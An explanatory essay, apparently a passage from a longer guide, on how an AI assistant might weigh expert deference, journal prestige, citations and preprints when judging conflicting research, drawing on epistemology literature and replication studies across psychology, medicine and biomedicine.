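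One objection is that most philosophers recommend Critical Thinking, so anyone who follows Credulity should adopt it. Huemer answers that he is addressing the philosophers, who have to judge his argument on its merits before there can be a consensus for others to follow. He also accepts that thinking for oneself can work better than deferring when a question is fairly easy and many of the experts, perhaps because of bias, haven't seriously tried to answer it. In that case, readers need some reason to believe that they are less biased than the experts. Grundmann also criticizes unrestricted critical thinking in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, where he counts it among the causes of public distrust in experts.

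Huemer's argument doesn't transfer well to the two trials, because two conflicting papers don't amount to a divided profession. An assistant that suspended judgment because the papers conflict would ignore that one trial had 80 patients and the other had 1,200.

### Should an authority's view replace one's own?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a stronger kind of deference called pre-emption. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), she argues that if I judge that someone is more likely than I am to get the truth on a question, their testimony should replace my own reasons on that question. I keep those reasons and can use them elsewhere, but I don't weigh them against the authority's word.

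The main argument for complete deference comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Lackey (2018) quotes at length in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose I am wrong more often than the authority, and I give its view extra weight without always following it. My error rate then equals the authority's when I agree with it, but stays at my own, higher level when I overrule it. Only complete deference lowers my error rate to the authority's in all cases.

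Zagzebski supports this with experiments on guessing. If a light is green 75% of the time, people guess green about 75% of the time, which makes them right 62.5% of the time if their guesses are otherwise random. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

Lackey's main objection is that pre-emption leaves no defence against a bad authority. If a pastor whom I regard as a moral authority tells me that women are morally inferior to men, I am supposed to set aside everything I know to the contrary. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can defeat the belief that its source is an authority, as it would if a doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey replies that I can only recognise a claim as outrageous by weighing it against what I already know, and pre-emption rules that out.

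This reply seems correct, and it matters most for people who are least likely to notice a problem. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may sincerely judge that the group's teachers are the best guides to the truth. Zagzebski says that communities must take outsiders' views of them seriously, but an insular community will have trouble recognizing this duty. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey adds the problem of experts who prey on the people who defer to them. Hexsel defends a narrower version of pre-emption that permits disagreement with an authority in limited cases, and argues that it doesn't leave people defenseless against such experts.

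Lackey also challenges Raz's argument directly, by pointing out that a reader who makes exceptions can be right more often than one who defers completely. Suppose an authority is right about 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims. In 50 cases the reader has a specific reason to think the authority has made a mistake, such as an arithmetic error in a table, and the reader is right in 45 of them. A reader who overrules the authority only in those 50 cases gets 940 right. But if the reader is right in only 20 of the 50, the total drops to 890, which is worse than the 900 from complete deference.

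Raz stipulated that the reader has no other relevant information. His argument therefore works for readers who can't tell their good disagreements from their bad ones. An assistant that has read only abstracts mostly can't. Reading the full papers may enable it to, and then Lackey's argument applies.

Pre-emption also gives no guidance when two authorities contradict each other, as the two trial teams do. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisors and weigh their testimony with everything else, as a jury does with expert witnesses. She thinks this makes good experts easier to identify, because a layperson can judge who explains things clearly and answers questions well. That seems optimistic, since a charming fraud can also explain things clearly and answer questions well.

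### Modesty, and institutions that fail predictably

Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) asks readers to treat their own opinion as one data point among the opinions of equally capable people, with no extra weight because it is theirs. He compares lay readers to sundials and specialists to atomic clocks, and says a sundial adds practically nothing once one has read the clock. His rule of thumb is to find the group most likely to know the answer and believe whatever it converges on. If the group doesn't converge, he recommends having little confidence in any answer, however good one side's arguments look.

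Lewis cites a poll in which 38 American economists were fairly evenly split on whether a minimum wage would hurt low-skilled employment. Someone who has just taken introductory economics may think they know a decisive argument against minimum wages, but the economists all know that argument too, so those who aren't persuaded by it presumably know something else as well.

People often object to deferring to experts on the grounds that the experts are biased or have a bad record. Lewis asks in response, "How are you better?" A field's poor predictions are a reason to trust its critics instead only if the critics predict better, and ideological bias probably affects amateur economists as well as professional ones.

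Critics say that strong modesty refutes itself, because most of the people it would treat as experts on disagreement reject it. Lewis has no clean solution, so he exempts modesty from its own rule. The exemption is ad hoc, as he more or less admits, but it makes little difference to questions about pill-reminder apps.

A more practical difficulty is double counting. In Lewis's example, Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely, while Beatrice and Charlie each privately think it is 40% likely. The average is 53%. If Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam, and Charlie treats her 60% as an independent opinion, the average becomes 60%, because Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times. Lewis suggests that people separate the view they would hold on their own from the view they hold after considering everyone else's. The first is usually more useful to report.

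Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who writes about AI, is much more willing to overrule experts. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, he asks when an outsider can expect to do better than established institutions. The chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty* introduces his method, which generalises the economic idea of an efficient market. He looks for three causes of failure: decision-makers who don't benefit from good decisions, information that one side has and the other lacks, and bad equilibria, in which everyone might gain if all changed together but nobody gains by changing alone.

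Academic publishing plausibly has three weaknesses. Editors don't take the drugs whose trials they publish, and readers can't see how the researchers handled the data. Researchers also send their best work to famous journals because hiring committees reward it, and committees reward it partly because the best work goes there.

Lewis sums up Yudkowsky's position as the claims that such failures are fairly common and that outsiders can reliably locate them. The second is much harder to establish. Yudkowsky warns in *Living in an Inadequate World* that sloppy reasoners will find inadequacy wherever they look for it. In the closing chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he says that modesty and immodesty are both bad heuristics because people overcorrect. Lewis finds the book's evidence thin, pointing to a criticism of the Bank of Japan that Yudkowsky took from a recognised authority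 and a medical treatment tried on one person.

If Yudkowsky is right that famous journals reward surprising results, an assistant has reason to discount their surprising positive findings, but not to discount everything they publish or to prefer whatever appears elsewhere. Lewis similarly notes that drug companies have an incentive to find favourable evidence but find it more easily when the drug works.

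### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five possible kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. An assistant can look for all five in the pill-reminder case.

A novice often can't assess two experts' arguments directly. Goldman says the novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, which is some evidence of greater expertise. He gives little weight to quick and polished answers, because a coached witness can give them too. The assistant can do better than this novice because it can see that one trial has fifteen times as many patients, and it can run the preprint's code.

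Like copied reports, hundreds of articles that cite the famous trial without testing the app add little evidence. Goldman counts a second opinion only if its holder would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. A journalist who rewrites the press release can't meet this condition. It doesn't require complete independence, though, so a reviewer who reads the authors' reasons, looks hard for objections and finds none can meet it.

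The journal's acceptance is a third-party appraisal that favours the 80-patient trial. The preprint may not have been appraised at all, which is different from being appraised unfavourably. Goldman points out that credentials partly reflect agreement, since authorities certify people who share their methods and basic beliefs. If a field is misguided, its credentials may only show that the people who hold them share its mistakes.

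On interests, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the difference may arise because companies choose to fund studies of better drugs, but the gap is large. If the app's maker paid for the journal trial, the assistant should trust its positive result less. If the maker paid for the preprint trial, its negative result becomes more convincing, because the maker would have preferred a positive one.

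Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check them, he argues, because some claims that only experts can assess at first become easy for anyone to check later. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. The results of research trials are rarely confirmed or refuted so clearly, though later and larger trials come close. A juror can't research an expert witness's past predictions, but an AI assistant can look up how the two teams' earlier findings fared.

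Track records also give credentials their value. If people with good records train or vouch for others, it is reasonable to expect those others to be good too. The inference weakens with each step away from the record, and a journal's reputation can be many steps away.

### What kind of expert is a journal?

The philosopher Ned Hall (2004), in *Two Mistakes about Credence and Chance*, distinguishes two reasons to defer to someone. A database expert has more information than I do. An analyst expert is better than I am at judging what information shows. The difference matters when I learn something, *E*, that the expert doesn't know. I can't simply copy a database expert's opinion any more, because it leaves *E* out. With an analyst, I should adopt the probability that they would assign if they knew *E*:

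$$P(\text{claim} \mid E \text{ and the analyst's probability for the claim given } E \text{ is } x) = x$$

The researchers who run a trial know about every patient who dropped out and every analysis they abandoned. The journal's reviewers usually see less, and contribute mainly by judging whether the methods support the conclusion. Readers usually see only that the journal accepted the paper, not the reviewers' full analysis. The journal's decision was based on the evidence available at the time, and may also have depended on how interesting the paper was.

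An assistant that has found the preprint may well know something that the journal's reviewers didn't. It should ask what those reviewers would say if they saw both trials. They would probably tell it to give more weight to the larger one, so deferring to their skill can mean disagreeing with the paper they accepted.

An analyst's skill also may not carry over to other fields. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) discusses experts who pass judgment on questions outside their field, such as Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a medical treatment. Ballantyne argues that such experts should usually be much less confident, partly because they may not know enough to see what they are missing. But many questions belong to several fields at once, so some trespassing is hard to avoid.

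A journal's standing may be a poor guide when a question falls partly outside its field, such as whether a pill-reminder app works. A medical journal's reviewers might judge the trial's design expertly but miss that the app records a dismissed reminder as a pill taken. The journal's standing in medicine would then be no reason to trust the trial's count of pills taken.

### Costly signals and inherited advantage

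The best argument for credentials may be that they are hard to fake. Anyone can now generate a plausible manuscript in an afternoon, but getting it into a famous journal takes months and exposes it to people who might find its flaws. Economists call this a costly signal, and it separates good work from bad only if bad work is harder to publish there.

The harm from deferring to credentials also depends on who the author is. A famous laboratory, an experienced mentor and fluent English all help a paper get into a famous journal, but none of them makes its claim true. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker describes the moral side of this problem. A speaker has a credibility deficit when listeners believe them less than they should, and a credibility excess when listeners believe them more than they should. When prejudice causes the deficit, Fricker calls it testimonial injustice,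 which wrongs the speaker as a knower.

Fricker treats credibility deficits as the central problem and thinks an excess is usually an advantage. José Medina (2011) objected that credibility is comparative, so an excess for some people can help create a deficit for others. Medina's view fits the two trials well because they contradict each other, so giving one undeserved credit reduces the other's credibility.

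A defender of credentials can reply that trusting preprints less is not unjust if preprints really are less reliable. That is fair for the average preprint, but people who write unusually good ones still lose out. In the invented figures used earlier to explain screening off, a reader who knows only the venue would put a well-designed preprint trial at 60% instead of 80%, and a weak journal trial at 76% instead of 40%.

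Credentials can be both informative and unfair. Suppose that, among well-connected authors, 20% of sound papers and 4% of unsound ones reach a famous journal, while among outsiders the figures are 5% and 1%. Acceptance is then equally strong evidence of soundness for both groups, with a likelihood ratio of 5, even though outsiders are four times less likely to get it. But absence from the journal is only weak evidence against a paper. It lowers a 50% chance that the paper is sound to about 45% for a well-connected author and 49% for an outsider.

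Given these numbers, an assistant should give a paper real credit for acceptance and hardly any penalty for lacking it. This assumes that connections help sound and unsound papers equally. If connections raised the acceptance rate of insiders' unsound papers to 10%, acceptance of an insider's paper would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.

Deferring to credentials can also exclude whole kinds of knowledge. Hicks (2023), in *Teaching ethics of expertise in Critical Thinking*, criticizes textbooks for telling students to believe impartial sources with the right credentials, ignoring decades of feminist philosophy and science studies. Hicks wants to start from several sources of expertise, including lived experience. Patients who gave up on the app may know better than either team why it failed them, even though they are not experts on its average effect.

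### Should AI readers defer less than people, or more?

These philosophers were writing about people, and some of their premises fail for an AI system. Hardwig's layperson lacks the time and training to examine the evidence. An assistant can read both trials in full, along with many of the papers they cite, and check the calculations. But it can't find out for itself whether the patients took their pills. So it needs to rely on the people who collected the data about as much as a human reader does, and it needs to rely less than that reader does on the people who judged the manuscript.

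Huemer's argument for deferring to experts assumes that the reader has no exceptional cognitive advantages over them. This is already false of AI for some kinds of checking. The AI agents that Axiom Math used to formalise the classification of finite simple groups in October 2026 found errors that specialists had left in print. Huemer also worries that readers overrate their own impressions. AI systems may do this too, but developers can measure the problem on questions with known answers and train against it, which is much harder to do with the general public.

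Lewis's question, "How are you better?", is a good test of when an assistant should overrule a credentialed source. The assistant has a good answer if it reran the analysis and the improvement disappeared, but not if it only says that researchers are biased, especially because it learned from researchers' writing and may share their biases.

Another reason for AI systems to make their own assessments is that many people now use AI assistants as experts. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that thinking for oneself is an appropriate ideal for people who serve as experts to others. An assistant that only relays a famous journal's conclusion fails Goldman's condition, since it would have relayed the conclusion whether or not it was true, and a user who treats the journal and the assistant as two sources counts the journal twice. An assistant can reduce this risk by following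 Lewis's advice and reporting its own reading of the evidence separately from its view after considering the experts.

One argument for more deference is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 people judge a claim independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a million users ask one model that is right 90% of the time and always gives the same answer, they will all be wrong on the other 10% of claims. Real people also copy each other, so the actual difference is smaller. A model that always sides with famous journals also repeats its mistakes to everyone. Shared errors are therefore a reason for caution about any uniform policy, and particularly about confidently contradicting a consensus, but they don't show that models should defer to prestige.

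The case for deferring to credentials is stronger when researchers deceive deliberately. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, notes that language models let dishonest researchers fabricate text, images, data and code faster than ever. Suppose an assistant's checks pass 90% of sound papers and 5% of unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 18. If dishonest researchers revise 10% of the unsound papers against the same model until they pass, the ratio falls to about 6. A forger can privately test a paper on a model thousands of times, but not on a journal's reviewers.

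Lee mainly warns against treating AI evaluation tools as neutral judges of credibility. One group of models, trained on 96 psychology studies, predicted with 65% to 78% accuracy whether other studies would replicate. The training labels were the replication teams' own verdicts, by which 39% of the original studies had replicated. But when researchers pooled the original and new data, 68% of the studies still showed a statistically significant effect in the original direction. A model trained on the teams' verdicts doesn't directly predict how much confidence a claim deserves on all the evidence, although its developers presented it as a way to improve confidence in findings. Someone who defers to such a tool instead of to journals is still deferring to an authority, and still needs to know what it is good at.

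AI readers should probably defer less than people do on anything they can check within a paper, such as its arithmetic, its code and whether its conclusions follow from its results. They should defer about as much as people do on whether the data are genuine, and perhaps more where someone has a motive to fool them. They don't have to place that extra trust in a famous journal. Lee notes that predatory journals will publish fabricated findings as "peer reviewed", so the label is easy to get in some places. Pharmacy refill records held by someone outside the research team would be harder to forge than a manuscript, and would be better evidence of whether the patients kept up with their pills.

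## Whether findings in prestigious journals hold up more often

A journal's name is evidence of a finding's reliability only if findings published there hold up more or less often than findings published elsewhere. Researchers have tested this mainly in psychology and medicine. Prestigious psychology journals look about as reliable as others, or possibly less reliable. Trials in prestigious medical journals seem to be somewhat more accurate than those in other journals. There is very little direct evidence from other fields.

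### About half of findings in well-known journals replicate

The largest recent test comes from SCORE, the programme on research credibility in the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims, all positive results, from 164 papers. The papers appeared between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields ranging from economics and education to psychology and sociology. Independent reviewers checked each replication plan beforehand, as did an original author if one agreed to. The typical replication had more than a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

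Of the papers, 49.3% replicated by the usual standard, a statistically significant result in the original direction. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. In about 10% of papers, the new result was significant in the opposite direction.

Researchers don't agree on how to measure replication success, so the team tried 13 measures, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the old and new data, which is generous because every original result was positive. The lowest comes from checking whether the original effect falls within the replication's margin of error. That test is oddly harsh, since a replication that finds a much *larger* effect also fails.

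Differences in replication rate between disciplines were small compared with the uncertainty. Economics had the lowest rate (42.5% of 24 papers) and education the highest (63.1% of 13), but if all six disciplines were equally replicable, differences at least this large would occur by chance about three times in four.

SCORE can't show whether findings in more prestigious journals hold up more often, because it sampled only fairly prominent journals. Tyner and colleagues say that adding less prominent ones might have raised or lowered the replication rate. They also didn't look for features that predict replication. A companion analysis, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared measures of repeatability with other potential indicators of credibility and found mostly weak relationships, with a median absolute correlation of 0.08.

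SCORE provides a baseline. If an assistant says a positive social science finding is 90% likely to replicate because it appeared in a well-known journal, the assistant is badly overconfident.

Earlier projects had the same limitation. *Pandora's Box* summarises three of them, which replicated 39% of studies from top psychology journals, 61% of 18 economics studies and 62% of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer and colleagues, 2018). The 62% is much higher than psychology's 39%, but the projects tested different kinds of studies. With only 21 studies, the underlying rate for *Nature* and *Science* could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

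### How a field can pass for a venue

The psychology project shows how easily a difference between subjects can look like a difference between journals. The Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) drew on three journals. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* publishes social psychology, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Learning, Memory, and Cognition* publishes cognitive psychology, and *Psychological Science* publishes both. This table shows how many findings replicated by the standard of statistical significance, which gives 36% overall. (The 39% above reflects the replication teams' own verdicts.)

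| | Social psychology | Cognitive psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist journal | 7 of 31 (23%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| *Psychological Science* | 7 of 24 (29%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

Of the two specialist journals, the social psychology journal has the higher impact factor, but its findings held up half as often. That gap seems to reflect subject rather than prestige, because *Psychological Science* shows almost the same gap between the two subjects within a single journal. Within each subject, findings in *Psychological Science* held up five or six percentage points more often than those in the specialist journal, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples this small.

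An assistant that learned how reliable journals are from these results, without knowing the studies' subjects, would therefore distrust a good cognitive study because it appeared in a social psychology journal, or trust a weak social study because it appeared in a cognitive one.

### Psychology: more prestige, no more replication

Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, looked for links between impact factor and three signs of quality. For two of these, they used 45,144 psychology and neuroscience articles containing 667,208 statistical tests.

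Prestigious journals reported test results more accurately. A program recalculated each test and flagged results the authors had reported on the wrong side of the significance threshold. There were about 4 such errors per 100 tests in the journals with the lowest impact factors and just under 2 in those with the highest. Nearly all of the difference came between impact factors of 0 and 2, so this finding gives no reason to prefer a famous journal to an ordinary decent one.

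Among significant results, however, the data supported the claimed effect a little less strongly in journals with higher impact factors. The study's measure of the probability that an effect is real fell from about 0.90 at the lowest impact factors to 0.87 at the highest. There is strong evidence for this difference, but the difference is too small to matter when judging a single paper.

The most relevant test used 190 replication attempts from eight projects, of which 80 succeeded. Findings from higher-impact journals replicated less often. In a logistic regression, the slope on the logarithm of impact factor was −0.822 (95% interval −1.433 to −0.255), which means the odds of replication were 56% lower for each one-unit rise in the logarithm. Dougherty and Horne describe this as a 30% decrease in replication success, but a logistic slope applies to odds. Assuming natural logarithms, doubling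 a journal's impact factor multiplies the odds by about 0.57, which would lower a 50% chance of replicating to 36%.

That would be a large effect, but the evidence for it is weak. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a model with the effect than one without it, was only 1.5. When the authors dropped the other main predictors, it slightly favored no effect. When they kept those predictors but excluded eight articles from journals with impact factors above 10, it rose to 6.6. A result that varies this much with reasonable changes to the analysis shouldn't change anyone's beliefs much.

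The analysis may also not have fully separated the effect of venue from that of subject. Dougherty and Horne adjusted for area of psychology, but they assigned areas to journals rather than to individual papers. A general journal publishes both social and cognitive psychology, and the table above shows how differently the two replicate. The 190 studies weren't a representative sample either, because replicators choose which studies to repeat and are probably more drawn to a startling result in a famous journal than to one in an obscure journal.

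Still, a slope in this direction would be surprising if prestigious psychology journals were much more reliable than others. The study is therefore much better evidence against a large benefit from prestige than for a penalty.

### Citations are no better

An assistant that instead relied on how often the paper itself is cited could end up favouring less reliable work. According to Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate ‘get more citations’*, the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) analysed 80 replications and found that papers that failed collected 16 more citations a year than papers that succeeded. Among the 21 papers in *Nature* and *Science*, the gap was 38 to 44 citations a year. UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* reports their suggestion that reviewers may apply lower standards when results are more interesting.

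The explanation is plausible, but the finding may not be robust. Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed the data and found 139 usable records instead of 80, but could not work out how the original 80 were chosen. The original statistical model also assumes that the variance of citation counts equals their mean, whereas in these data the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639, because a few papers are cited far more than the rest. Raff ran six simple versions of the analysis, and none showed that papers that failed to replicate attracted more citations.

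Raff blames the unstable results on pooling fields and journals with different citation rates, the same problem as in the psychology table. In a model that separated fields and tracked citations year by year, citations showed no link to replication in psychology, economics or social science, but a positive link in medicine and, in a separate analysis, in machine learning.

Researchers seem to cite a paper only a little less after it fails to replicate. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 psychology papers and estimated that citations fell by an average of 14% after a published replication failure. A paper could have that large a decline and still be among the most cited in its field, so a high citation count is a poor sign that a finding has survived testing.

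### Methods in the laboratory sciences

Brembs (2018), in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, reviewed evidence from several other fields. Most of it concerns the quality of methods, which researchers can measure without repeating any experiments:

- **Crystallography.** Computer models of molecules in *Cell*, *Nature*, *Science* and similar journals fitted known physical constraints worse than average, even after allowing for how complex the molecules were.
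- **Animal experiments.** Across 2,671 publications, papers in higher-ranking journals were less likely to report assigning animals to groups at random. They were no more likely to report that the person assessing the outcome didn't know which animals had received the treatment.
- **Neuroscience.** One analysis found no relationship between journal rank and statistical power. Another, of cognitive neuroscience and psychology, found lower power in higher-ranking journals.
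- **Psychiatric genetics.** In 81 studies linking genes to psychiatric traits, higher-ranking journals published smaller samples and more exaggerated effects.

The genetics result has some support from a larger sample. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* compared the first reported effect with the later pooled estimate for 663 biomedical associations. Exaggeration in the first reports rose modestly with impact factor in three of eight subgroups, including the genetics of psychiatric and neurological disorders, and did not fall in any subgroup.

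Brembs overstates the case in writing that not a single study shows higher-ranking journals publishing the soundest experiments. By Brembs's own count, two of four studies in medicine found that higher-ranking journals met more of the criteria for good evidence, and one study found fewer duplicated images in them. Statistical reporting errors also count less against these journals than the review suggests. Brembs cites an analysis of 18 journals in which errors rose with impact factor, but they fell with impact factor in Dougherty and Horne's much larger sample.

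The review's more cautious conclusion, that reliability doesn't clearly depend on venue, is easier to defend. Even this conclusion applies best to the fields Brembs covers in detail, which include little medicine.

### Medicine: trials in prestigious journals are somewhat more accurate

Direct replications of clinical studies are scarce. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found eligible replications for only 24 of 89 highly cited studies. However, medical researchers often run many trials of the same treatment, which allows another kind of test.

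Heidenreich, Eisemann and colleagues (2023), in *Study results from journals with a higher impact factor are closer to "truth"*, compared trial results with meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials into one pooled estimate. They used only meta-analyses from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews, whose authors had rated the evidence as moderate or high quality. They treated each pooled estimate as a stand-in for the truth and measured how far each trial's result fell from it. A score of 1 means a trial is as far from the pooled estimate as the average trial in its meta-analysis.

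Across 2,459 results from 446 meta-analyses, trials in higher-impact journals were closer, and the score fell by 0.026 for each one-point increase in impact factor (95% interval −0.031 to −0.021). The paper's abstract gives −0.023 with an interval of −0.32 to −0.21, which must be a misprint because it doesn't contain the estimate.

Impact factors have risen over the years, so Heidenreich and colleagues divided each one by the average in their sample for that year. One adjusted unit was worth about 4.4 points of ordinary impact factor in 2018. A journal with an impact factor of 48 that year would be about ten units above one with an impact factor of 4, and its trials would score about 0.26 lower on average. That difference is noticeable, but individual trials vary so much that impact factor explained only 3.8 percentage points of the variation. Heidenreich and colleagues strongly discourage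 trusting a particular result because of its journal.

This method risks circularity because it compares each trial with a pooled estimate that includes that trial. Suppose a trial's result is 10 points away from the average of the other trials. If it carries 5% of the weight in the meta-analysis, it will be 9.5 points from the pooled estimate. If it carries 40%, it will be only 6 points away, because it has pulled the estimate towards itself. Large trials get more weight and are more likely to appear in top journals, so those journals could look more accurate even if they weren't.

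To limit circularity, Heidenreich and colleagues excluded any trial with at least half the weight in its meta-analysis and adjusted for the weight of the rest. The adjustment reduced the association only slightly. The association was also weakest in meta-analyses with fewer than ten studies, where each trial tends to carry more weight. If circularity were the main cause, it should have been strongest there. Circularity therefore probably doesn't explain most of the finding, although comparing each trial with the pooled result of the *other* trials would have been a cleaner test.

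The explanation is less clear. The reviewers' ratings of each trial's risk of bias accounted for less than 5% of what impact factor predicted. Good journals may pick up on something these ratings miss, or the average of seven ratings may be a poor measure of quality. The sample also covers only randomised trials on questions where the evidence was fairly good, and only about one Cochrane meta-analysis in ten qualified in a pilot check. The link with prestige might differ where the evidence is weaker.

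An earlier study seems to disagree, but it examined the size of reported effects rather than their accuracy. In *Journal impact factor, trial effect size, and methodological quality appear scantly related*, Saginur, Fergusson and colleagues (2020) examined 189 trials from 29 Cochrane reviews and found no significant association between publication in a high-impact journal and larger reductions in deaths. After adjustment, a trial that cut deaths by more than half had 2.5 times the odds of being in a high-impact journal, but the 95% interval ran from 0.6 to 10, which is compatible with anything from moderately lower odds to much higher ones. Even if a journal's effects are typical in size, they could be more or less accurate than those published elsewhere.

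Saginur and colleagues' data contain another example of a difference in subject matter that looks like an effect of venue. High-impact journals published more statistically significant results when all the trials were pooled, but there was no significant association among trials of the same treatment.

Heidenreich and colleagues cite earlier research showing that small trials in the most prestigious journals reported more favourable effects than small trials elsewhere, a difference not seen among larger trials. However, they found little sign in their own data that small trials in high-impact journals are especially inaccurate. In the pill-reminder case, where the famous journal published the smaller trial, the assistant therefore has some reason, but not a strong one, to be wary of a striking result from 80 patients.

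### Why retraction counts mislead

Journals retract papers that turn out to be fraudulent or seriously wrong. Brembs reports that the most prestigious journals have the most retractions, mostly because of fraud. However, retractions are an imperfect measure of how many bad papers a journal publishes, because they also depend on how many of those papers somebody catches.

Suppose two journals each publish 1,000 papers. The famous one publishes 10 bad papers, and its many readers get 5 of them retracted. The obscure one publishes 20, and its few readers get 2 retracted. The famous journal has two and a half times as many retractions even though it published half as many bad papers.

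Brembs thinks extra scrutiny is at most a small part of the explanation. More readers should also mean more citations, yet journal rank explains about 80% of the variation in retractions and only about 20% of the variation in citations. This argument isn't very convincing, because readers cite a paper for many reasons besides having noticed it. Citation counts for individual papers are also much noisier than totals for whole journals, so the two percentages may not be comparable.

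Only about 0.05% of published papers have been retracted, so an assistant can learn very little about a journal's other papers from how many the journal has retracted. It should still stop relying on a paper that has been retracted.

### What a journal's name is worth, by field

Dividing the odds that findings hold up in one journal by the odds in another turns these results into rough likelihood ratios.

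In the Open Science Collaboration's figures for psychology, the ratio is about 1.3 in favour of *Psychological Science* over specialist journals in the same subject (95% interval 0.55 to 3.2). Based on Dougherty and Horne's slope, the ratio is 0.57 for each doubling of impact factor (interval 0.37 to 0.84).

Converting the medical estimate to an odds ratio takes another step because Heidenreich and colleagues measured distance from the pooled estimate instead of success or failure. If a trial counts as accurate when it scores below 1, and errors follow a bell curve, the sample's average score of 0.98 implies that about 58% of trials were accurate. Ten more adjusted units of impact factor would lower the average score to about 0.72 and raise the accurate share to about 73%, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. The weaker slope in small meta-analyses would give about 1.3.

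A similar calculation for psychiatric genetics, based on the 663 associations, compares journals one standard deviation above and below the average impact factor. The ratio for reporting a less exaggerated effect than usual is about 0.45. This is a low-end figure, since most other subgroups showed no relationship.

| Field | More prestigious venue compared with less prestigious | Plausible ratio |
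|---|---|---|
| Psychology | General against specialist journal, or double the impact factor | 0.4 to 3, probably near 1 |
| Medical trials | Impact factor of about 48 against 4 in 2018 | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| Psychiatric genetics | High against low impact factor | 0.45 to 1 |
| Economics, education, political science, sociology | No direct comparison | Unknown |

These ranges are rough, and a different definition of "accurate" would change the medical one. They are estimates for someone who hasn't read the paper, though the medical range already accounts for a trial's weight, which depends largely on its size. Reading the paper could raise or lower the others, for instance by showing how surprising its claim is.

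The small ratios make some sense, because acceptance at a selective venue is partly luck. Dougherty and Horne describe an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which two independent panels reviewed the same sample of submissions. The organisers estimated that about 60% of decisions were arbitrary, compared with 78% if the panels had decided at random. In an older experiment, researchers resubmitted 12 published psychology articles under different authors' names, and most were rejected for serious flaws in their methods.

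In the pill-reminder case, the assistant estimated a 24% probability that the app works, based on the two trials' sizes and results. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 for the famous journal would raise this to about 38%, and using the top of the medical range would raise it to about 42%, so the assistant would still favor the larger trial's result. However, these ratios compare one journal with another, and the larger trial is a preprint.

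## How reliable preprints are compared with journal articles

The 1,200-patient pill-reminder trial is a preprint, so comparisons between journals can't settle how far to trust it. Researchers have studied at length how much papers in biology and medicine change between the preprint and the journal version. They have much less evidence on how preprints as a whole, including those that no journal ever publishes, compare with journal articles. That comparison matters more to an assistant that has just found a preprint.

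### What changes on the way to a journal

The largest comparison so far is *Tracking claim changes from preprint to publication across 72,644 biomedical studies* (2026). The researchers matched preprints on bioRxiv, a large biology server, to their later journal versions. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to extract one primary claim and two secondary claims from the abstracts, then to rate how much each claim had changed and whether its wording had become more cautious or more confident.

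The primary claim was unchanged in 39.8% of pairs, slightly changed in 50.0%, and substantially changed in 10.2%. Claims became more cautious in 8.4% of cases and more confident in 4.2%.

Four people independently labelled 550 of the pairs to check the model's labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.67 between the people and the model and 0.76 among the people themselves. So on average, the model did almost as well as another human rater would have.

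The study is itself a preprint, and a researcher who had reviewed it for a journal posted some good criticism of it on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints. The main worry is that the model seems to have read both abstracts together before choosing the claims. Suppose a preprint's abstract says that a drug shrinks tumours and slows their growth, and the journal version drops the part about shrinking. The model might choose only the claim about slower growth, because both versions mention it, and report no change. Extracting the claims from each version separately would show how much this matters.

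The same reviewer points out that the model and the human raters reached opposite verdicts, "major" and "unchanged", on about 2% of pairs. That share is small, but it matters more when the major-revision rate is only 10%. The figures on caution are less reliable. Another reviewer on PREreview notes that the model found a shift in confidence in 25.5% of 470 validation pairs, while the human experts found one in 11.1%.

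The share of substantial revisions also fell over the years, from 17% to 5.7%. The first reviewer found this intriguing, and the paper contains no explanation for it. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because substantial revisions were more common in papers that took longer to reach a journal, and the sample includes recent preprints only if a journal published them quickly. The rate would therefore drop in the latest years even if preprints hadn't improved.

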